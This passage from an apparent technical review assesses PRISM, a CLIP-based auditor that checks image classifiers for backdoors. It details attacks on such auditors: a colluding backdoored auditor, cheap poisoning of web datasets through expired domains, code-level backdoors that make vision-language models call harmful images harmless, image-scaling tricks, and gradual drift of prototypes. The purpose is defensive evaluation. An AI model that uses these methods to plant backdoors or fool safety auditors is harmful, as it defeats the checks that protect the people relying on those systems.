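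The stability test also slows detection. The full detector takes 29 milliseconds on an A100 chip to process four versions of each image, while a variant that processes only the original takes 13. PRISM takes 12.5 milliseconds on the same type of chip, so adding the full detector could more than triple the total processing time.

### Training models to resist

Adversarial training is meant to make the model itself harder to fool. The developer computes perturbations during training and teaches the model to give the correct answer despite them. Xu, Dai and colleagues tested UnivIntruder on 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers hardened in this way. The attack success rate was between 14.7% and 30.4%, far below the 96.5% average for ordinary classifiers, but the hardened models labelled only 56% to 64% of the perturbed images correctly.

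Hardening usually reduces accuracy on clean images, which ranged from 83.5% to 95.5% across the 13 classifiers. The three above 95% all used extra training data. Hardening also makes training take much more computation, because the developer has to keep generating new perturbations.

The rule for combining the two models determines how much a hardened classifier helps. Multi-Shield can output a wrong answer only if the classifier gives it, so hardening the classifier limits wrong answers even if CLIP is easy to fool. For the five hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers that Villani and colleagues tested, nearly all the protection against the attack on both models came from the classifier, and adding CLIP improved it by only 3.3 percentage points on average.

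PRISM lets the auditor overrule the classifier, so an attacker who fools CLIP can replace a hardened classifier's correct answer with a wrong one. A PRISM defender would therefore need to harden the auditor too. One option is adversarial training of CLIP's image encoder, which again somewhat reduces clean accuracy. Villani and colleagues suggest this as a next step for Multi-Shield.

The loss of accuracy might matter less in an auditor than in a classifier. PRISM stayed accurate on German traffic signs even though CLIP misnamed most of them, so an adversarially trained CLIP that names somewhat fewer objects correctly might still be a good auditor. This is a guess, because Xu and colleagues report no test with such an auditor.

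### Cleaning the image

Another option is to remove or counteract the perturbation when the image arrives. Xu, Dai and colleagues tested three methods of this kind on classifiers. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then uses an image generator to remove the noise, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. TPAP adds a computed change to the image to cancel the attacker's. IG-Defense adjusts the activity of important neurons inside the classifier without changing the image.

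| Defence and dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 48.8% | 93.9% | 87.5% |
| IG-Defense, CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 23.1% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| TPAP, CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 49.0% | 93.0% | 79.5% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 79.1% | 18.7% | 71.1% | 64.8% |
| IG-Defense, ImageNet | 83.4% | 11.2% | 76.2% | 52.3% |
| TPAP, ImageNet | 70.6% | 0.6% | 69.8% | 32.4% |

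Despite TPAP's apparently excellent 0.6% on ImageNet, the classifier labelled only 5.2% of the attacked images correctly. It no longer labelled them "hen", but nearly always gave them another wrong label.

DiffPure fits an auditing system best because it works on the image, so one cleaned copy could go to both models. IG-Defense would protect only the model it adjusts. DiffPure lowers accuracy on unattacked images by a moderate amount, about six percentage points, but half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 still worked, even though the attackers had not adapted their patterns to the defence.

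### When the two models see different images

An auditor can also approve a wrong answer because it receives a different picture than the audited model does. Each image model takes input of a fixed size, such as 224 pixels wide for PRISM's usual CLIP and 32 pixels wide for a CIFAR-10 classifier. If each model's software resizes the original upload separately, the two resized images may differ in more than size.

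Because of cropping, two models may receive different parts of the same photograph. Software that keeps only the central square of a photograph measuring 1,600 by 900 pixels discards 44% of it. Software that squeezes the whole photograph into a square keeps the edges, so an object near the edge may appear in one model's input but not the other's.

The method of shrinking matters too. Some software keeps a regular sample of pixels and ignores the rest. Shrinking an image from 2,000 pixels wide to 200 then uses one pixel in ten in each direction, or 1% of the total. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker chooses that 1% so that the small version shows something different from the original. Software that averages neighbouring pixels is much harder to exploit because every pixel affects the result.

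Suppose resizing gives the audited model an image of a frog with a backdoor trigger and gives the auditor an image of an airplane. The audited model outputs "airplane", and the auditor agrees. The margin is high, so PRISM accepts the answer even though the auditor never received the frog image.

To fix this, the system should decode, crop and shrink each upload once, using a method that averages pixels, and give both models the result. If they need different sizes, it should shrink the image to the smaller size and enlarge that copy for the other model. The auditor loses some detail, but it checks the same content that the audited model receives. Any later step, such as showing the image to a human reviewer, should use the same copy. A shared copy does not stop a perturbation like UnivIntruder's, which would still reach both models.

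## An auditor with a backdoor of its own

Typographic attacks and adversarial perturbations can fool an auditor that nobody has tampered with. An attacker with access to the auditor's training would need neither, because they could plant a backdoor that makes the auditor approve the wrong answers it is supposed to catch.

Freezing the auditor's weights, as PRISM does, rules out later tampering but preserves any backdoor the auditor had already learned. A checksum only confirms that a downloaded file is identical to the published one, so if the published model has a backdoor, the defender's copy has it too.

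### Collusion and the margin

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM with either a clean CLIP or one of three backdoored versions as the auditor. The audited model was a CIFAR-10 classifier with the BadNets patch as its trigger.

| Auditor | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CLIP | 93.9% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor with a different trigger | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Backdoor with the same trigger and a different target class | 93.9% | 0.0% |
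| Backdoor with the same trigger and the same target class | 93.7% | 100% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a defender who tested only ordinary images could not have told these auditors apart.

The margin explains the results. In the earlier invented example, the classifier called a triggered frog "airplane", and the margin with a clean auditor was 0.887, below the threshold of 0.992.

Now suppose the same trigger makes the auditor answer "ship". It might score "ship" at 0.45 and "airplane" at 0.15. The margin falls to exp(−0.30) = 0.741, and PRISM rejects "airplane" by a wider gap than before. The auditor's backdoor helps the classifier's attacker only if both backdoors have the same target class. If both target "airplane", the auditor might score "airplane" at 0.45 and "frog" at 0.25. The margin is then exp(0.20) = 1.221, and PRISM accepts the wrong answer. The prototypes stopped most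 typographic attacks, but they evidently gave no protection here.

The 0.0% ASR in the third row understates the risk because the ASR counts only the classifier's target class. Here PRISM replaces "airplane" with the auditor's answer, "ship", so whoever planted the auditor's backdoor gets the label they wanted.

The second row also leaves out two cases. If an image contains only the auditor's trigger, the auditor may overrule a correct answer from the classifier. If an image contains both triggers, and both lead to "airplane", the two models agree and PRISM accepts the answer. Full collusion therefore doesn't require a shared trigger, since an attacker can put both triggers in the same image. Both outcomes follow from PRISM's rule, but the four experiments did not test them.

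### How little poisoned data CLIP needs

CLIP is unusually easy to backdoor through its training data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) used CC3M, a set of about 3 million captioned web images. They added a patch covering less than 1% of the picture to 300 images, or 0.01% of the total, and paired those images with captions that mentioned the target class. Models trained on this data then assigned patched images to the target class about half the time, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Comparable attacks on ordinary classifiers needed to poison about 1% of the training data.

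Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, reached an ASR of 100% with the same share of poisoned data and a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. For a vision transformer, the type of encoder in PRISM's usual auditor, they poisoned 0.1% of the data. The patch then worked 99.8% of the time, but slightly warping the image worked only 12.2% of the time.

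PRISM's auditor learned from about 2.3 billion images. Poisoning 0.01% of them would take about 232,000 images, but an attacker might need far fewer. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned images were about as effective in a dataset of 3 million as in one of 50,000. With only 75 poisoned images, the attack weakened once the dataset exceeded a million. The number of poisoned images therefore seems to matter more than their share, up to some limit, but these experiments were too small to show where the limit lies for datasets of billions. Larger models were also easier to backdoor than smaller ones.

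### What it costs to poison a web dataset

An attacker also has to get the poisoned images into the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that buying expired web domains is a cheap way to do this. Large image datasets are usually lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new pictures with the old captions.

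Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million images. Huang and colleagues cite this work but give the price as $10. An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-2B-en, presumably the LAION version behind PRISM's usual auditor, for $1,000.

This price covers only control over the images, and a working backdoor may cost more. The buyer cannot change the captions, so he has to find domains with images whose captions already mention his target class. Carlini and colleagues simulated such an attack on a local copy of LAION-400M, using a CLIP model of the same design as PRISM's auditor. When they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model assigned one particular image to the wrong class they had chosen 60% of the time. A backdoor is harder because it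 has to work on any image that contains the trigger. On CC3M, three poisoned images changed the answer for one image 40% of the time, whereas Carlini and Terzis used 300 for a backdoor.

The method affects only people who download the dataset after the purchase, so it can't be used on a model that has already been trained. Carlini and colleagues also looked for past attacks by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In CC3M, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who had replaced every image with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they checked only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains with altered images. They did not search LAION-2B.

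Dataset publishers can prevent such replacements by listing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each image, so that downloaders can discard any picture that has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the original study adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned them. But a hash cannot protect against a picture that was already harmful when the publisher listed it.

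### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues found a probable backdoor in CC3M that seems accidental. They trained a CLIP model on the dataset, scored each image by how far it stood apart from the others, and looked through the highest-scoring ones. Some were placeholders for missing pictures. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of these, about 0.03% of the dataset, a larger share than Carlini and Terzis needed for a deliberate backdoor.

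The researchers checked whether models had learned to treat the cake picture as a trigger by searching for a pattern that would make a model match any image to the cake caption. They did this for their own model and for one released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models. The OpenCLIP model has a ResNet-50 image encoder and was trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind. The patterns they found worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images for their own model and 98.9% for the OpenCLIP model.

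PRISM's usual auditor also comes from OpenCLIP, but it is a different model trained on different data, and the finding does not concern it.

Huang and colleagues regard the recovered patterns as confirmation of the backdoor. The success rates alone are weaker evidence, because such a search can also succeed on a model without a backdoor, as the UnivIntruder attack did on dozens of ordinary classifiers. Running the same search for captions that occur only once would show how much the repeated cake pictures contribute. Still, those pictures look much like a deliberate poisoning attack and could plausibly have had the same effect.

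### Does collusion need two supply chains?

Xu and colleagues argue that full collusion is unlikely because the attacker would have to compromise "two disjoint model pipelines", one of which produces a widely used public model. This is reasonable for the system they tested, because a small classifier trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images shares no data or weights with CLIP. An attacker who poisoned CLIP's web data would also have to choose a target class before knowing which classifiers CLIP would later audit.

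Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) partly support this view. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, they consider it often impractical for an attacker to control the training of a modern vision-language model. The expired-domain attack doesn't require such control, but Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used it.

However, the two pipelines are not always separate. Many developers build a classifier by adding a small final layer to a public image encoder. If the auditor uses the same encoder, a single backdoor could affect both models. Carlini and Terzis tested such classifiers and found that a backdoor could work on CLIP's zero-shot predictions but not on the added classifier. A shared encoder therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor will affect both models, but it lets an attacker try to affect both by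 compromising only the encoder.

Two vision-language models with different encoders may learn from the same web pages, so an attacker could poison both with one purchase of expired domains. In the birthday cake case, two models trained separately on different datasets apparently acquired the same false association, which suggests how this might happen. Huang and colleagues recovered a separate pattern for each model, so their results don't show whether one pattern would work on both.

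A more serious problem for the argument is that the attacker may not need to plant anything in the auditor. If the auditor's weights are public, anyone can use them to search for a pattern that already pushes it towards a chosen class, as UnivIntruder does with CLIP. An attacker who supplies only the classifier could then train it to respond to the same pattern, so that both models give the same wrong answer. Nobody seems to have tested this on PRISM, and the pattern might not move the auditor far enough. But Xu and colleagues' claim holds only for an attacker who has to plant both backdoors.

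A buyer can also give both models a single supply chain, as when a hospital gets a diagnostic classifier and a specialist auditor from one vendor, or a company retrains both models on the same contractor's labels. A defender can reduce the risk by choosing an auditor that shares neither an encoder nor training data with the audited model.

### Backdoors in a model's code

A downloaded model usually includes code as well as weights. The code specifies which calculations to perform with the weights, and an attacker can hide a backdoor in the code without changing the training data.

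The backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built adds one conditional step to the model's calculations:

new internal state = old internal state + T × s.

T is 1 if the input text contains a trigger word and 0 otherwise. The vector s moves the model's internal state towards the attacker's chosen behaviour. Without the trigger, the extra term is zero and the model works exactly as before. Ordinary retraining does not remove the step because it changes only the weights, and the step is in the code.

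In one test, the researchers asked two generative models, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5, whether images were harmful. When the question contained the trigger word, both models judged every harmful image in two datasets to be harmless. Their accuracy on questions without the trigger did not change.

This version of the attack would be difficult to use against PRISM because the defender writes all the text its auditor receives. A rare trigger word would never appear in that text, and a common one would make the auditor misbehave all the time, which the defender would probably notice. The danger is greater for an auditor that reads a user's request or a chatbot's reply, since an attacker can put the trigger there. Earlier attacks of this kind changed the labels of classifiers, so it may also be possible to attack an auditor with a trigger pattern in the image.

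An attacker can also cause collusion through shared code. Developers reuse the same software packages and text encoders in many products, and Briglia and colleagues warn that one compromised component can affect several services. If a defender runs both the classifier and the auditor with the same altered package, training them on separate data offers no protection.

Reading the code is not a reliable safeguard. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models. In 15 minutes, none of them raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version of each model. They then got a warning that there might be a backdoor and five more minutes to look. One found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP, an older model. The study was small, and specialists with a week might do much better. But the participants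 had only a few files to read, while a real download can contain hundreds.

A sensible precaution is to load the downloaded weights into code from the model's original developer instead of the supplier's code. This doesn't help if the original code is compromised or the weights contain a backdoor.

### Detectors and their false alarms

Briglia and colleagues also propose a detector that monitors the model while it runs. The model's internal state usually changes gradually from one layer to the next, but the added vector causes an unusual jump. The detector measures the cosine similarity between each pair of neighbouring layers, learns the normal pattern from clean inputs, and raises an alarm when an input departs from it.

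Another detector, AMDET, checks a finished text encoder before anyone uses it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Assimilation Matters* that a trigger word makes the encoder's representations of all the words in a sentence very similar, because most of the encoder's attention goes to the trigger. AMDET searches for an artificial word that has this effect. The search takes five to six minutes on one high-end graphics card.

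The table below shows results for both detectors. For AMDET, the paper gives precision, the share of flagged models that had a backdoor. The false-positive rates are calculated from that precision, assuming each test included equal numbers of benign and backdoored models.

| Detector | Model | Backdoors detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer monitor | BLIP | 92.4% of triggered inputs | 9.9% |
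| Layer monitor | Qwen3-VL | 100% of triggered inputs | 2.6% |
| AMDET | CLIP | 91% of backdoored models | about 13% |
| AMDET | LongCLIP | 96% of backdoored models | about 13% |
| AMDET | SigLIP | 79% of backdoored models | 0% |

The layer monitor's false alarms would be a burden in practice. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a false-positive rate of 2.6% produces about 260 false alarms for each real one. But the monitor can help an investigator by identifying the word that caused the alarm. On Qwen3-VL, it identified the right word in 499 of 500 cases.

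AMDET's false-positive rate may be higher than the table suggests. In the paper's tests of individual settings on CLIP, precision at the default thresholds was 75.7%. With equal numbers of benign and backdoored models, that precision would mean a false-positive rate of about 31%.

Some false alarms occur because benign models can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found an artificial word that makes the text encoder of OpenAI's official CLIP ignore the rest of the sentence, although nobody planted this weakness. AMDET tries to separate such natural weaknesses from planted backdoors by changing the artificial word slightly and checking how its effect fades. The effect fades smoothly and evenly around a planted backdoor but irregularly around a natural weakness.

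AMDET also needs a second model for comparison that is presumed benign, such as the official CLIP or an earlier model from the same family. When the researchers removed the comparison, AMDET detected no backdoors. It can therefore help check a modified copy of CLIP, but it cannot establish that the official CLIP is clean. It searches only for triggers in text, whereas the trigger in PRISM's collusion test was a patch in the image.

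A developer who trains an auditor can look for poisoned images in the data instead. Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP model on the suspect data, then compare the embeddings of images in random batches. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 images rarely contains more than one poisoned image. The trigger gives that image an unusual embedding, so even its nearest neighbours are far away. One of their scores is

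outlier score = average of (distance from the image to its k-th nearest neighbour / the same distance for each of its k nearest neighbours).

If the distance is 0.9 for the image and 0.45 for each of its neighbours (invented numbers), the score is 2. A typical image scores about 1.

A refined version of this score ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 99.9% of the time when the trigger was a patch and the model was a ResNet-50. For a vision transformer, the figure was 95.3%. It fell to 70.8% when the attacker put the patch only on images whose captions already named the target class, but that attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

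Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest. The ASR of most attacks fell below 1%, with little effect on clean accuracy. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, this means discarding about 1,000 images for every poisoned one, which a developer with millions of web images can easily spare. A defender who downloads a finished auditor usually cannot run this check, because it requires downloading the training images, and some will have changed or disappeared.

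### The trust chain

Xu and colleagues propose a way to use an auditor that may have a backdoor. In what they call a trust chain, a trusted model first checks the auditor, which then checks the classifier.

They tested it on LC25000, a dataset of microscope images of tissue. General-purpose CLIP has learned little about such images. QuiltNet, a vision-language model for this field, has learned more, but a hospital may have less reason to trust its supplier than CLIP's. The researchers planted the same backdoor in QuiltNet and the classifier, and assumed CLIP was clean.

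| System | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| CLIP alone | 53.7% | 0.6% |
| QuiltNet alone | 75.2% | 98.1% |
| CLIP audits the classifier | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| QuiltNet audits the classifier | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Chain, step 1: CLIP audits QuiltNet | 79.2% | 3.2% |
| Chain, step 2: the checked QuiltNet audits the classifier | 95.8% | 4.5% |

Neither model works well as the only auditor. CLIP blocks most attacks but overrules too many correct diagnoses, while QuiltNet keeps accuracy high but approves the attacks.

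In the chain, a triggered image makes both the classifier and QuiltNet give the target class. CLIP does not react to the trigger and gives that class a low score, so the first step rejects QuiltNet's answer. The second step then presumably uses CLIP's scores in place of QuiltNet's and rejects the classifier's answer for the same reason. On a clean image, the first step usually accepts QuiltNet's answer. QuiltNet recognizes tissue better than CLIP, so using its scores keeps the second step from rejecting the classifier's correct diagnosis.

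Out of 1,000 clean images, the chain would get 42 wrong, compared with 121 when CLIP audits the classifier directly, but the ASR rises from 3.5% to 4.5%. This looks worthwhile for a hospital that has to use a suspect classifier. However, the classifier alone would get only 13 wrong, so the chain would still add about 29 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 images.

The chain depends on CLIP's weights and the code that runs them being clean. It also depends on CLIP scoring the target class below some other class, even on tissue images, which it often misclassifies. The result comes from one dataset and one pair of backdoors, and the trigger was not designed to fool CLIP. A pattern computed using CLIP could get past the first check, and QuiltNet's backdoor would then let it through the second.

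Xu and colleagues also recommend the chain as a remedy for the full collusion they tested on CIFAR-10. But the backdoored auditor in that test was CLIP itself, so CLIP could not serve as the trusted first model. The defender would have to trust the training of another model, such as SigLIP, instead.

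## Weak knowledge, ambiguous images and learning from the input stream

A clean auditor can misjudge images even when nobody has added text or adversarial perturbations to them. It may have little knowledge of the kind of image it checks, or an image may resemble two classes. PRISM's auditor also learns from the images it accepts, so the people who send them have some influence over its later judgments.

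### Auditing signs that the auditor cannot name

CLIP alone classifies only 25.1% of the GTSRB traffic signs correctly. This is well above the 2% or so expected from guessing among the 43 classes, although Xu and colleagues call it nearly random. PRISM also doesn't need the auditor to classify a sign correctly, because its threshold tests only whether the auditor's support for a label is about as strong as usual for that class.

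Suppose CLIP tends to mistake 50 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs (the numbers here are invented). For images labelled "speed limit 50", the accepted margins average 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no skew, so the threshold is 0.96. A clean 50 sign with a margin of 0.975 passes, even though CLIP scores "speed limit 80" higher. A stop sign with a trigger for "speed limit 50" might have a margin of only 0.90, because CLIP scores "stop" much higher, so PRISM rejects the label. But an 80 sign with the same trigger might have a margin of 0.97 and pass. A threshold low enough to accept correct labels can therefore also let through attacks between similar signs.

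PRISM's average attack success rate (ASR) of 3.6% on GTSRB covers 42 source classes, so it doesn't show how often attacks between similar signs succeed. The choice of target made little difference. Averaged over nine attacks, the ASR was 3.1% when the target was "speed limit 20" and between 0.4% and 2.9% for four other target signs.

PRISM rejected 96.3% of the triggered signs that had fooled the classifier, but also 6.8% of the clean signs that the classifier had named correctly. Out of 1,000 clean signs, the classifiers got 980 right on average, and PRISM rejected about 67 of those answers. In the end, 934 answers were correct, so PRISM's substitute labels were right for only about 21 signs. On CIFAR-10, where CLIP recognizes the classes well, PRISM rejected about 53 correct answers per 1,000 images, but its substitutes were right for about 65.

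Losing 46 correct answers per 1,000 signs is a lot if attacks are rare. The attacks on GTSRB had an average ASR of 79.0% without a defence, so PRISM prevents about 75 attacker-chosen answers per 100 triggered signs. It therefore reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 6% of all inputs carry a trigger. The true threshold is higher, because some of the answers PRISM substitutes on triggered signs are also wrong. But an error that an attacker can cause at will is more dangerous than an accidental one, so a defender may well accept the loss.

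In these results, the loss doesn't consistently shrink as the auditor gets better at naming the images, though a defender might expect it to.

| Images | Auditor | Auditor's accuracy alone | Clean accuracy lost under PRISM | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CLIP | 13.4% | 1.6–1.9 points | 0.8–1.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Qwen2.5-VL | 64.5% | 4.5–4.8 points | 3.6–8.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | CLIP | 25.1% | 4.6 points | 3.6% |
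| Tissue (LC25000) | CLIP | 53.7% | 10.8 points | 3.5% |

CLIP is very poor at identifying house-number digits, but it was a better auditor for them than Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model that identified most of them. The prototypes probably explain CLIP's success. The prototype of an "8" comes from images the classifier labeled "8", so CLIP only needs embeddings that separate the digits. Its poor result on LC25000 would make sense if its embeddings separate tissue types poorly.

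This makes the auditor less independent. Where CLIP's knowledge of a class is poor, much of its information about that class comes from the model it is checking. If a classifier regularly labels 30 km/h signs as 80, the prototype for "speed limit 80" will include 30 km/h signs, and PRISM will be more likely to accept the mistake.

### Images that resemble two classes

Although Xu and colleagues left triggers that add features of the target class out of their main tests of the auditor, they did try one in an appendix. Each attacked CIFAR-10 image was

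(1 − α) × original image + α × target-class content,

where α is the blend ratio. At a ratio of 0.1 the added content is faint, and at 0.5 the result is like a double exposure. The table shows how often each system gave the target class. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) is an older defence that removes suspicious neurons from the classifier.

| Blend ratio | Backdoored classifier | With ANP | With PRISM | Unpoisoned classifier |
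|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 60.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 80.1% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 89.5% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| 0.5 | 94.8% | 26.1% | 26.7% | 33.6% |

PRISM did not clearly beat ANP at stopping the attack, although Xu and colleagues say it did below 0.4. It did keep clean accuracy at about 92%, compared with 80% to 88% for ANP. As the blend towards the target class gets stronger, the auditor detects more of that class in the picture, and more attacks get through. This suggests that blending reduces the disagreement between the two models, rather than increasing it as Xu and colleagues suggest.

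The last column supports the decision to treat strong blends separately. The unpoisoned classifier has no backdoor, so it gives the target class only because of what the picture shows. It did so more often than PRISM at every ratio, which suggests that the backdoor causes few of PRISM's remaining errors. The answer "airplane" is no longer plainly wrong when half of the picture comes from airplanes.

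Xu and colleagues' boundary is harder to defend. They consider images with a ratio of 0.4 or more outside the scope of a backdoor defence, but at 0.4 the unpoisoned classifier still assigned 86% of images to a class other than the target. They report no test with people, who might have described many of these images as a frog with a faint airplane over it.

Whether or not such an error counts as a backdoor, the safe response to an ambiguous road sign is to slow down or look again. PRISM always returns one class and gives no warning, although the auditor's two highest scores will be close. A system could refuse to answer when the gap between them is below a threshold. This would probably work on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs CLIP may give similar scores to several speed limits even when the picture is clear, so the system would refuse too often.

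Ambiguity between two classes doesn't help the attacker if neither is the target class. In a feature-mixing backdoor, the trigger is a blend of two images from ordinary classes, such as a cat and a dog, while the target might be "airplane". *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), which introduced PRISM's predecessor CGD, used this attack because mixing makes CLIP's predictions ambiguous, which might hide poisoned images from a method that uses CLIP's uncertainty.

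PRISM checks only the support for the classifier's label. If that label is "airplane" and the auditor scores "cat" and "dog" at 0.26 each and "airplane" at 0.18 (invented numbers), the margin for "airplane" is exp(−0.08) = 0.923, and PRISM rejects the label. The ASR fell from 85.0% to zero in the version with one source class and from 77.7% to 2.2% in the version with all source classes. PRISM's answer may still be arbitrary, since a mixture of a cat and a dog has no single correct label.

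### Why PRISM has to keep learning

Xu and colleagues removed parts of PRISM one at a time and chose the best settings for each reduced version. The table gives averages over the 11 attacks.

| Version | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 71.4% | 0.2% | 92.3% | 3.4% |
| No updates from the stream | 70.8% | 5.0% | 87.9% | 23.7% |
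| No prototypes | 69.8% | 2.1% | 84.3% | 8.5% |
| No skewness correction | 71.1% | 0.5% | 91.6% | 2.8% |

Updates matter most on traffic signs. Without them, the average ASR rose to 23.7%, and the simple BadNets patch succeeded 41.2% of the time. A fixed threshold presumably cannot correct for CLIP's bias towards some signs. Prototypes matter more for accuracy, because without them PRISM relies only on CLIP's poor knowledge of sign names.

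The skewness correction contributed little here and slightly raised the ASR on the GTSRB traffic signs. However, ζ = −2 worked best on every dataset with the correction, whereas without it the best value was −2 on the CIFAR datasets and −3 on GTSRB. A reliable default is useful to a defender who has no labelled images and so can't search for the best value.

### Streams full of triggered images

A system that learns from its inputs must withstand hostile ones. Xu and colleagues tested a flooding stream with more than 90% triggered images, a periodic stream that alternated waves of clean and triggered images, and a mixed stream that contained triggered images from the start. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 20% in all three, and clean accuracy fell by less than 5 points. In another test, the ASR was about 12% when triggered images outnumbered clean ones by 50 to 1, a share of traffic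 that few attackers could supply to a busy service.

They also tested a poisoned start, in which every image in the first batch contained a trigger. They ran four attacks this way, with triggered images making up 10%, 25% or 50% of the stream. The highest attack success rate was 10.9%, for the blended trigger at 50%. The same attack reached 8.0% with a clean first batch, so the poisoned start added only 2.9 points, which was the largest increase in the 12 comparisons.

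The text anchors protect PRISM before it has any prototypes. A frog image with the trigger gets little support for "airplane" because it doesn't resemble a caption about airplanes. But this test used CIFAR-10, where CLIP does well without any prototypes. Poisoned inputs at the start of the stream would probably do more damage on traffic signs, where the text anchors are much less reliable.

Xu and colleagues attribute the good results to selective updating, arguing that triggered images fail the test and so never enter the records. This may not be the whole explanation, because even with a clean start, the ASR of the blended trigger rose from zero to 8.0% as triggered images grew from 10% to 50% of the stream. Either some triggered images entered the records, or there were too few clean images to build good records quickly.

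### Images that pass the test and shift the records

These experiments all used ordinary triggers, which CLIP does not react to. They did not include images designed to pass the test and slowly change what PRISM accepts. An attacker who supplied the classifier has an advantage, because the trigger already makes the classifier answer "airplane" for any image. The image only has to look enough like an airplane to the auditor. A weak blend or a frog with "Plane" written on it could be enough.

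Each accepted image pulls the airplane prototype towards the attacker's images and can lower the threshold. In the earlier invented example, the threshold for "airplane" was 0.992. If it came from 1,000 images and the attacker adds 200 with a margin of 0.995 each, it falls to about 0.975. The auditor's score for "airplane" can now be up to 0.025 below the top class's score, instead of 0.008. The attacker can then send images with even lower margins.

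How far such an attack can move an average depends on how the average treats old data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a security system that accepts any data point within a fixed distance, or radius, of the average of earlier points. The best strategy is to place each new point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the input that the attacker eventually wants accepted. If the system started with n points and gives every point equal weight, i attack points can move the average by at most

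ln(1 + i/n)

radii. If the system always averages over n points and drops old ones, the shift is i/n.

With 1,000 starting points, moving an equal-weight average by one radius takes about 1,700 attack points, and moving it by three takes about 19,000. If the average forgets old data, the same shifts take only 1,000 and 3,000. PRISM weights all accepted images equally. Xu and colleagues chose this rule over one that favours recent images because equal weighting resists drift, and Kloft and Laskov's result supports that choice.

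The protection is weak while n is small. PRISM's usual first batch has 256 images, or about 25 per class on CIFAR-10, and about 43 well-placed images would then move a prototype by one radius. On GTSRB, the batch has about six images per class, and about ten well-placed images would be enough.

An attacker who controls only part of the traffic has less influence. Kloft and Laskov showed that for a forgetting average, an attacker who supplies a share ν of the points can expect to move it at most ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. That is 0.11 radii for a 10% share and 1 radius for a 50% share. But PRISM keeps separate records for each class. The "speed limit 20" sign makes up 0.5% of GTSRB's training data. If it is equally rare in the stream, an attacker could supply half of the images in that class while sending only about 0.5% of all traffic.

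These bounds apply only loosely to PRISM, which tests a margin between classes rather than a distance from one average. The text anchors also limit the damage, because they make up half of the score and stay fixed. If they favour "frog" over "airplane" by 0.12, a triggered frog image would pass only if it matched the airplane prototype better than the frog prototype by more than 0.10. The attacker would have to move the prototype much less on traffic signs, where the text anchors may barely distinguish two speed limits.

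### Evidence from systems that learn while in use

Face recognition is a close parallel because some phones add newly accepted images to the stored record of their owner's face. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) simulated an attacker who presents a series of faces that lie between his own and the owner's. The system accepts each one and updates its record, until it accepts the attacker's real face as well as the owner's. This worked in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker knew the recognition network, and in about 15% when he did not. PRISM's auditor is usually public, so an attacker would know the network, but a prototype based on thousands of images would move much more slowly than a record of one face.

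Other evidence comes from research on test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to unlabelled inputs while in use. Most of these methods change some of the model's weights or internal statistics, which PRISM never does. Early results were alarming:

- Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, lowered a model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8% with ten poisoned inputs.
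- *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports a success rate of over 92% for targeted attacks in which malicious images made up 5% of a batch.

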